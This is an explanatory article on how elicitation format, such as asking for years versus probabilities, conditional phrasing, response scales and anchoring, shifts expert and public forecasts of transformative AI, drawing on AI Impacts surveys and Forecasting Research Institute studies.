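# How the format of the question shapes expert forecasts of transformative AI

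## What is an expert asked for in a forecast of transformative AI, and how could the format matter?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, so governments, companies and research funders rely partly on expert judgement. Some researchers collect this judgement by sending questionnaires to people who publish on machine learning. Others run forecasting tournaments, in which participants are scored for accuracy. Still others write scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures, and ask experts to choose among them or to make forecasts that assume one of them happens.

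The elicitation format is the wording, response scale and order of the questions, together with the information that researchers show the experts. It could change both what experts say and how accurate their forecasts are.

### One belief, four answers

Suppose an expert holds a single, settled set of beliefs. She gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 60% by 2070. The remaining 40% covers arrival after 2070 and the possibility that it never arrives.

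If an interviewer asks an expert for the year transformative AI will arrive, she may say "2050", the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. She may equally say "some time in the 2030s", because she gives that decade a 30% probability, more than any other. She can't give an average date, because she gives some probability to "never". If asked how likely arrival is by 2040, she says 35%. If asked to choose among (1) arrival by 2040, (2) arrival between 2040 and 2070, and (3) arrival later or never, she picks the third, because she gives it 40%, compared with 35% for the first and 25% for the second. If asked for a story, she may write about a laboratory that automates its own research in 2033, because she thinks that future is the most important to prepare for. She would put the chance of that exact sequence of events far below 1%, but the story wouldn't include that estimate.

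She has answered honestly throughout, but her choice of scenario alone would make her look like a sceptic, while her story alone would suggest that she expected upheaval within a few years.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Superforecasters, a group selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, on average put 45.0% on slow progress and 12.6% on rapid progress, which leaves about 42% for moderate. A forecaster with those probabilities who could choose only one option would choose "slow", even though they thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than not.

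The answers discussed so far differ because they describe different features of one belief, but answers can also contradict each other, meaning that no single belief could produce both. Let F(y) be the probability that the event has happened by year y. In the fixed-years format, respondents are given a year and state the probability that the event happens by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, they are given a probability and state the year by which the event reaches it. Both answers come from F, so if F(2050) is 50%, a consistent respondent gives 2050 a probability of 50% and names it as the 50% year. An expert who names 2050 as her 50% year but gives a 30% probability of arrival by 2050 has contradicted herself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on a survey of AI researchers, calls the two formats "logically equivalent" but adds that respondents did not treat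 them that way.

### Keeping the event the same

Comparing question formats makes sense only if the event being forecast stays the same, and transformative AI is loosely defined. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as yardsticks. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal of room for judgement and added a longer definition that several kinds of system could satisfy. One is AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016. Another is AI that can do all the work human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that then drives a transition comparable to those revolutions.

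These definitions mix what a system *can* do with what it has *done* to the world. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three moments: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The two have forecast different events, so it would be a mistake to count the fifteen years between them as an effect of format.

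### Forecasts with and without an assumption

An unconditional forecast takes all possibilities into account, while a conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario or event has occurred. If the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility, the unconditional probability is the average of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the probability of its scenario.

Take the same expert and two scenarios, "AI progress is rapid up to 2030" and "it is not". She gives the rapid scenario 25%. If it comes true, she puts transformative AI by 2040 at 80%, and otherwise at 20%. Then

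0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 20% + 15% = 35%,

which agrees with what she said when the interviewer asked her directly. Had she answered 50%, something would have to give. With conditional forecasts of 80% and 20%, an unconditional 50% requires a weight of one half on the rapid scenario, twice what she stated. No weights at all could bring the answer above 80% or below 20%.

The same arithmetic explains how a high conditional forecast can be consistent with a lower unconditional one. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in US output for the late 2040s, and of 3.5% if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid. But they gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14.0%. The two forecasts are consistent if the other two scenarios average a little over 2.3%. This is a rough check, because the weighted-average rule holds for probabilities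 and means, but not exactly for medians. For one person with consistent beliefs, the unconditional median must still lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians.

Karger and colleagues checked that each participant's scenario probabilities added up to one and that the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. They invited participants whose answers were flagged to revise them, but the revisions changed the group forecasts little. Answers that pass these checks are consistent with one another but may still be inaccurate.

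### Why accuracy is harder to test than content

Researchers can compare the content of forecasts as soon as they have the answers. For example, they might find that one group gives an event a 30% chance while a similar group, asked in another format, gives it 50%.

Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires knowing the outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an early example of poor calibration from the US Weather Bureau. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell only half of the times the forecaster had given it a probability of 80% or more.

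The same paper introduced what forecasters now call the Brier score. In the version common today for yes-or-no events, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Our expert gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2040. Her score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 if it arrives by then and (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 if it does not. Brier's original formula also adds the squared error on the probability of "no", which doubles both figures and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.

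Brier squared the errors so that forecasters would have no incentive to report something other than what they thought. The expert who believes the probability is 35% and reports it expects a score of 0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225, or about 0.23. If she rounds down to 0%, she expects 0.35, and if she reports 50%, she gets 0.25 whatever happens. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting 35%, and the same holds for any other belief she might have.

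The score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the original formula. The actual forecaster, who gave high probabilities on some days and low ones on others, scored a better 0.19.

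Weather forecasters can do all this because they get a new outcome every day. Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all. A forecast that it will arrive by 2050 can't be scored until then unless it arrives sooner, and even then it yields only one outcome. If it does arrive by 2050, the group that said 50% will score better than the group that said 30% (0.25 against 0.49), and if it doesn't, the 30% group will score better (0.09 against 0.25). A single result cannot show which format produces better probabilities. The gap does already show that at least one of the two averages is wrong, since the same information cannot justify two different probabilities for the same event.

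Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a system will pass a given test by a given date, and researchers can use those questions to compare formats. It is uncertain whether the results also apply to forecasts of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short-term, sharply defined questions may be poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones.

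### Does the format distort a belief or help to create it?

If the format does change the answers, psychologists have offered two accounts of why, which Slovic (1995) describes in *The Construction of Preference*. On the first, the respondent holds a belief before the question is asked, much as a patient has a temperature before anyone takes it, and the format adds error to the measurement. On the second, the respondent constructs the answer while responding, partly from what the format provides.

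Most of the evidence Slovic reviews comes from gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Both carried some risk of loss. People chose the two about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount to win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

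Preference reversals persisted when sceptical economists raised the stakes and tightened the controls. They disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experts on transformative AI work under none of those conditions, which is a reason to expect format effects among them too. The analogy is limited, though, because a selling price is a matter of taste, whereas a forecast can be right or wrong, and knowing the facts might make an expert's forecast less sensitive to format.

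A small experiment by O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, comes closer to forecasting. Participants in a training course played a taxi driver taking a passenger to Heathrow airport, on a route that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding. Others first gave a time that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding, which should be longer. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. Participants seem to have turned a vague sense of "very likely" into a number when asked, rather than reading the times off a clear mental probability curve, which should have produced different averages. The evidence comes from only one course.

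AI experts may be in a similar position. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that many survey respondents were giving "essentially off-the-cuff responses", without models or any attempt to break the question into parts. Participants in the study by Karger and colleagues, by contrast, received historical data and spent eight hours on average, so a finding about quick questionnaires may not apply to them. An expert may also have real knowledge that does not take the form of a single probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard elicitation methods assume that expert knowledge takes this form, which decision theory does not guarantee.

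If the format of a question distorts a belief that experts already hold, researchers can hope to measure the distortion and subtract it. But if experts form their answer only when asked, there is no undistorted figure to recover, and the sensible aim is to find the format that helps them think best.

### How to tell that the format made the difference

The clearest evidence about the effect of format comes from randomly assigning people from one pool to different versions of a question and comparing their average answers. Apart from the format, the groups differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of their respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions.

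O'Hagan used the same design to test the order of questions. Participants in ten courses judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. One version asked for the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million; the other version reversed the order. About 90 people answered each version. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions, and this pattern held in every course, with a single reversal in one of them. Because the versions were assigned at random, the order is the only plausible cause, but the design can't show how much it would have changed any particular person's answers.

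To detect a contradiction within an individual, researchers have to ask the same person both versions, as in the casino study, where gamblers first chose between bets and then priced them. This also removes differences between people from the comparison. But the first answer can influence the second, because respondents remember what they said and may want to appear consistent, which would hide part of the format's effect. Researchers can randomize the order or leave a gap between the two sessions, though news about AI may change respondents' beliefs during a long gap. Procedures that invite people to reconcile their answers, like the checks in the growth study, improve the forecasts as a set but erase some of the evidence of how much the answers differed between formats.

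Asking the same people twice tests the effect of a question's format only if the format changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed 49 researchers who answered the same version of a question in 2016 and 2019, and found that their forecasts had moved further into the future. Because the version was the same both times, format cannot explain the shift.

The weakest way to test the effect of format is to compare two separate surveys that used different formats. The surveys will usually also differ in their date, participants and definition of the event, and any of these can change the result a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2060 to 2047 between similar surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. If the organisers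 had also changed the format between the two surveys, a reader could easily have attributed the thirteen-year shift to that change.

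## Does asking for a year give a different answer from asking for a probability?

Asking for a year does give a different answer from asking for a probability. Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose organisers assign the two formats at random. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of human-level AI, has led the survey four times. In 2016 her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the machine-learning conferences NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. In 2022 it invited half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part and received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those it reached. Grace ran a fourth edition in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

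### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and each respondent kept one format for the whole survey. The longest horizon was 50 years for every milestone except HLMI. The 40-year horizon was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that the team kept so that the editions would remain comparable.

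Either way, a respondent supplies three points on her probability curve F(y). The organisers then fit a smooth curve to the points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that depends on two numbers, one for the shape and one for the stretch along the time axis. If the respondent's points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), a computer looks for the gamma curve F that makes

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

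as small as possible. Finally the organisers average everybody's curves, year by year, giving the two formats equal weight. The headline date, such as 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 edition, is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell for later dates. The probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, so the team removed those answers. A few people who were asked for a year wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100 million years.

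### One respondent, two medians

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw median answers from 2023. A hypothetical respondent gives the median answer for whichever question format she receives.

If asked to name years, she gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 fits these points closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

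If she is asked for probabilities, she says 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The closest gamma curve has a shape of about 1.25 and a scale of about 42.5. It gives 13%, 27% and 50% at those dates, so her median is now 40 years. The curve also reaches 90% after roughly 115 years, but that figure comes from the mathematics of the gamma family, since she said nothing about any date beyond 40 years.

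The organisers would see these two curves as coming from two different people. The average of the curves is about 38% after 20 years and crosses 50% after about 27 years, a median that neither set of answers contains.

### How large is the gap?

The table compares Adamczewski's 2023 medians with those in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The first three rows come from respondents who named years and the last three from respondents who gave probabilities.

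| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2016 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 30% | 50% | 3% | 10% |

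In 2016, the median respondent who was asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent who was asked for a probability gave it only 30% over the same period. In 2023, the median forecast reached 50% at 20 years when respondents named years and at 40 years, twice as long, when they gave probabilities. The fitted and averaged curves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* give almost the same ratio, with medians of 17 and 34 years. Grace and her colleagues also found later forecasts in 2022 when respondents gave probabilities.

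In a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that controlled for gender, seniority, citations and region, respondents in 2016 who named years had medians about 29% shorter than those who gave probabilities. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Region had a larger effect, as respondents who had studied in North America gave medians nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

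AI researchers' forecasts became shorter in both formats between 2016 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 medians, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing answers given in the same format therefore shows whether researchers have changed their minds, but the two formats still give different answers about what date they expect.

Surveys before 2016 generally asked for years, which makes their dates look early next to the newer averages. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050. The 2016 edition of the expert survey gives 2061 for both formats together and 2057 for the respondents who named years, so format accounts for a few years of the difference. The definition probably accounts for more. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions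 as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than the expert survey's definition of doing every task better and more cheaply.

### Nearer milestones

The effect is less regular for particular jobs and tasks. With either format, the median respondent in 2016 gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within ten years. But answers differed widely for the job of AI researcher. Respondents asked for a year gave it a 50% chance of being fully automatable within 50 years, while those asked for a probability gave it a 10% chance.

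The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, and AI Impacts published the median answers. For 15 of the tasks, the median answer from respondents who named years put the 50% point at exactly ten years. If format made no difference, respondents who gave probabilities should have said about 50% for ten years. Their median was lower for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. For example, it was 27.5% for composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 and 65% for transcribing accented speech in a noisy room.

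The two formats differ much more clearly at high probabilities. For six tasks, including folding laundry and telephone banking, the first group, which was asked for a year, put the 90% point at exactly ten years. The second group, which was asked for a probability, gave those tasks only a 40% to 70% chance within ten years. Each task had only a few dozen respondents across both groups, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the second group was less confident on all six. For narrow tasks, the format seems toHave more effect on how sure people appear than on the date by which they see a 50% chance.

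By 2023, the two question formats also produced different median forecasts for at least one job. Adamczewski points out that respondents asked for the probability that retail sales would be automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when that probability would reach 50%, only about one in seven named a year after 2043.

### Two other surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a survey from 2019 and early 2020 that used both formats with 296 newly contacted machine-learning researchers. They forecast when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human, a somewhat easier milestone than HLMI. Respondents who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities. In a regression that included format and the demographic variables, format was the only significant predictor.

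The exception, a survey about a different event, found no significant difference between the formats. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. They fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and compared the medians (p = 0.882).

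The raw answers differ more than that result suggests. AI researchers who named years gave medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Those who gave probabilities put 25% on 2034 and 70% on 2100. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% around 2071, two decades later than the other group's date. The formats also differ at the upper end, as they did for laundry and telephone banking, with 2100 matched to 90% in one and 70% in the other. The formats may agree on the middle here because the study's method, unlike a straight line, fits each person separately. One null result about consciousness doesn't cancel repeated results about capabilities, but it does show that the gap may depend on the event.

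### Why would naming a year bring the event closer?

The years a respondent gives for a 10% and a 90% chance form an interval that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Psychologists call the task *interval production* when the respondent supplies the interval, and *interval evaluation* when the researcher supplies it and the respondent says how likely it is to contain the outcome. The fixed-probabilities format resembles production and the fixed-years format resembles evaluation, although a question about "within 20 years" fixes only one end of the interval.

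Asking for a value and asking for a probability tend to give different results in experiments on quantities that researchers can look up. People who produce intervals usually make them too narrow, so the true value falls outside more often than it should. The bias is smaller when people judge the probability that a given interval contains the true value. If AI researchers behave the same way, those asked for years should put their 10% year too late and their 90% year too early. Their probability curve would be steeper than that of researchers asked for probabilities, and the two curves would cross somewhere in the middle.

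Overly narrow intervals explain the results for the narrow tasks and the survey on subjective experience fairly well, but not the results for HLMI. In 2023, respondents who named years reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 5 years, compared with 10 years for those who gave probabilities. In 2016 the figures were 15 and 20 years. The whole curve is earlier for respondents who named years, including the low-probability end, which overly narrow intervals should have pushed later. Something else must be making their HLMI forecasts earlier, whether or not their intervals are also too narrow.

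One possible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities format lacks a "never" option. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives has no 90% year, because her probability never rises above 80%. She still has to fill in a number of years, so unless she writes "never", she has to invent a date, and any date is too early. In the fixed-years format she can give lower probabilities instead. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this problem made the dates in their survey too early, since their respondents could not choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities format. The explanation works best for the 90% year and explains little about the 10% year.

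Misreading the question could also make fixed-years forecasts look later than respondents intended. Some respondents seem to have treated the three horizons as separate periods and divided 100% among them. The organisers can spot this when the probabilities fall over time or add up to 100%. They can't spot it when someone writes 10%, 20% and 40% as the chances for three successive periods. That person means a 70% chance by the last date but is recorded as giving 40%, and nobody knows how many such answers there are.

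The 2016 team cited two studies co-written by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and found that the forecasting literature showed differences between the formats but gave "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions". The organisers therefore average the two. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same tendency among online workers in the pilot studies and also leaves open which format is more reliable. The experiments on intervals are a reason to lean towards asking for probabilities, especially about the far end of a forecast, but they mostly concern facts such as populations and distances, which people know something about and which don't depend on future events.

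The ten-year horizon of the 2016 questions ended in mid-2026, so researchers can now compare both formats' forecasts with what happened. The result will probably be hard to interpret, because all thirty-two milestones depend on the same decade of AI research. If progress was faster than experts expected, the format with earlier dates will score better on nearly every question, and if it was slower, the other format will. The milestones are therefore much weaker evidence about calibration than thirty-two independent events would be.

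### Every task, or every occupation

The survey also contains a second, larger format effect. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which concerns every *task*. Others forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI would seem to have FAOL already, or to be close to it. Yet the combined forecasts put the 50% chance of FAOL 77 years after that of HLMI in the 2016 edition (2138 versus 2061), 104 years after in the 2022 edition (2164 versus 2060), and 69 years after in the 2023 edition (2116 versus 2047).

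Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of each arriving within 20 years at a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Sarma and colleagues count this gap among the limitations of expert surveys in general.

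The organisers assign the questions at random, but the two versions differ in several ways at once, and Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ. Three of these differences in the questions are worth testing against the numbers.

Take the instructions first. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Perhaps those who forecast FAOL were allowing for war or collapse. In 2023 the *mean* probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose the events are the same and disruption, with probability d, rules them out entirely. Then

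(1 − d) × 34.7% = 12.3%,

which makes d about 65%. If machines could still take over all work after a disruption, d would have to be higher still. It is hard to believe that AI researchers on average expect a catastrophe of that size within 20 years, so the instruction can explain a part of the gap at most.

The second difference is the wording. Respondents may think of tasks as things done at a computer and of occupations as including physical work. They may also slip from what machines *could* do to what employers would adopt, even though the question tells them not to. Based on their test interviews, Grace and her colleagues consider both explanations possible. The write-in answers count somewhat against the first explanation. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers,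 followed by the sciences with 77. If respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named construction and repair more often.

The third difference is what comes before the question. Respondents reach FAOL only after forecasting the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming one of the last occupations they expect to be automated and forecasting that too. In 2016 the median for this last occupation was 100 years, and the median for FAOL, the next question, was 90. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median probabilities of automation within 50 years were 3.5% and 3%, respectively. People seem to have based their FAOL answer on the one they had just given. That would be reasonable, since all occupations can't be automated before the last one is. The HLMI question, by contrast, doesn't prompt respondents to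 think about which occupation would be hardest to automate.

But the search for the hardest case can't fully explain the gap either. "AI researcher" comes earlier in the sequence, and in 2016 its median was already 50 years, ten years later than HLMI, even though one occupation can't take longer to automate than all tasks together. So the gap starts before respondents think about the last occupation, unless they read ahead. Thinking about a concrete job, or seeing four jobs side by side, may be enough to make automation look harder.

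These figures best support question order as the explanation, but the survey always changes the wording, the order and the instruction together. Separating their effects would take only a few extra versions of the survey: FAOL without the list of jobs, HLMI after the list, and the instruction about disruption on either both questions or neither.

### What a single median year leaves out

Most readers never learn of the second gap. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, while one gave both. The organisers' own summaries have contributed to this. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years and added that the figure "biasedly" left out the answers on FAOL.

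Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and advises against reducing them to the year of a 50% chance. The original method puts that year at 2047 for HLMI, but the same curve gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance only by 2110. For FAOL, it reaches 80% in 2843. A single year hides this spread and the disagreement among experts. Adamczewski proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and reporting both a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also show the range of opinion, since the middle half of the experts gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%.

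He also tested whether the gamma curves distort the result. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match three points exactly, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, using more flexible curves changed the combined forecast very little.

The way answers are averaged matters more than whether the question asks for a year or a probability. The organisers take the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski takes the median, which rises later at first and then overtakes the mean, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Averaging the years instead doesn't work, because a handful of people answered "never" and the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) comes to about 784,000 years.

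The advice to report a range is sound regardless of the rest. Pooling HLMI and FAOL is more doubtful, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident in it. Pooling stops readers from picking the date they like, but the pooled median of 2073 lies between two contradictory answers, and few respondents to either question may believe anything close to it. He concedes that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of widely spread. The purist's description is correct on Slovic's second account, in which people construct their answers when asked.

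### "Assuming it happens this century"

A median can also shift because of a condition in the question that people leave out when they repeat the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example, in which the institute asked its standing panel of experts about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The question was a metaprediction, because the event to forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

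Panellists first gave the probability that this happens before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. They then estimated when it would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median years were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

It is tempting to report that experts expect artificial general intelligence by 2050. But the 50% applies only to the futures in which it arrives this century. To find the unconditional probability, multiply by 80%:

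- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The panel's median answers put the chance of transformative AI this century at 80% and, assuming it happens this century, the chance by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 0.8), which is the middle of 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Reporting the 2050 median without the phrase "assuming it happens this century" therefore makes the forecast seven or eight years too early. This result is approximate, because it relies on that straight line and treats the panel's medians as one person's answers. With the individual answers, the institute could work out an unconditional median for each expert.

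The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has its own conditions. One is the instruction about disruption. Another comes from the analysis, which fits gamma curves to the answers. Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so the fitted forecasts assume that the event will happen at some point, even when a respondent gives "never" a substantial probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges this assumption.

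The size of the shift depends on how likely arrival is. If p is the probability of arrival before 2100, the unconditional median is the year in which the conditional curve reaches 50% ÷ p. At p = 60%, the curve has to reach 83%, which on the panel's figures happens after 2065. An expert who puts p below 50% has no unconditional median year before 2100, but she would still give a year before 2100 in answer to the second part of the question.

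## Do the response scale and the numbers shown beforehand move the answer?

The response scale and the numbers shown beforehand can change the answers of members of the public by a factor of hundreds of thousands. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes. For comparison, it asked similar questions of 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

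The institute then gave the same pool of people a different version of the question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

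The first answer is 750,000 times the second for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times the second for extinction caused by AI. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, pointed out that this difference affects cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

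The institute did not assign the versions at random. Everybody answered in percentages first, so some of the change could come from answering the question a second time. But people who remember saying 5% have a reason to stay near it, and reconsidering alone is unlikely to make an estimate 750,000 times smaller. A few extreme answers can't explain the result either, because the figure is a median, so at least half of the institute's respondents must have written 1 in 15 million or lower. Small groups can drive other results in this kind of research. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, re-analysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it, and traced much of the effect to a small subset who gave extremely low answers.

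### The scale or the examples?

The second version both changed the scale and added the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Research on ordinary hazards suggests that both matter. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs had people estimate the likelihood of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and tested whether seeing the likelihoods of other risks helped. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and the comparisons did not weaken that effect. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates of more common hazards less. They did not make people's estimates agree more closely with their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

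People can give different answers even on scales with the same range. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that people in Scotland sometimes gave lower average estimates when they said on how many of 100 slopes or days an avalanche would occur than when they gave a percentage. A larger experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* gave participants a number and asked how large it felt. They read a risk of dying from the disease and rated it on a slider labeled only at its ends, "very low risk" and "very high risk". At all five levels of risk, the ratings depended on whether the number was a percentage or a frequency. If the same risk feels different in different formats, a person who has only a feeling of "very low" to go on will probably write down different probabilities on different scales.

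The institute also tried a list without its rarest example. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They may be very badly calibrated, or they may have meant that extinction is as unlikely as anything on the list, which would make their answer a rank rather than a probability. The medians partly fit the second reading. AI made up 40% of total extinction risk in the first version (2% out of 5%) and 50% in the second, so the ratio between the two risks stayed roughly the same while both fell sharply.

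To separate the effect of the response scale from that of the examples, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four versions of the extinction question, asking for either percentages or 1-in-X odds, each with and without the examples. A fifth version, with mostly common events as examples, would show whether people's answers move towards whatever probabilities they are shown.

### Anchoring

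Anchoring occurs when a number people see beforehand pulls their later estimate toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

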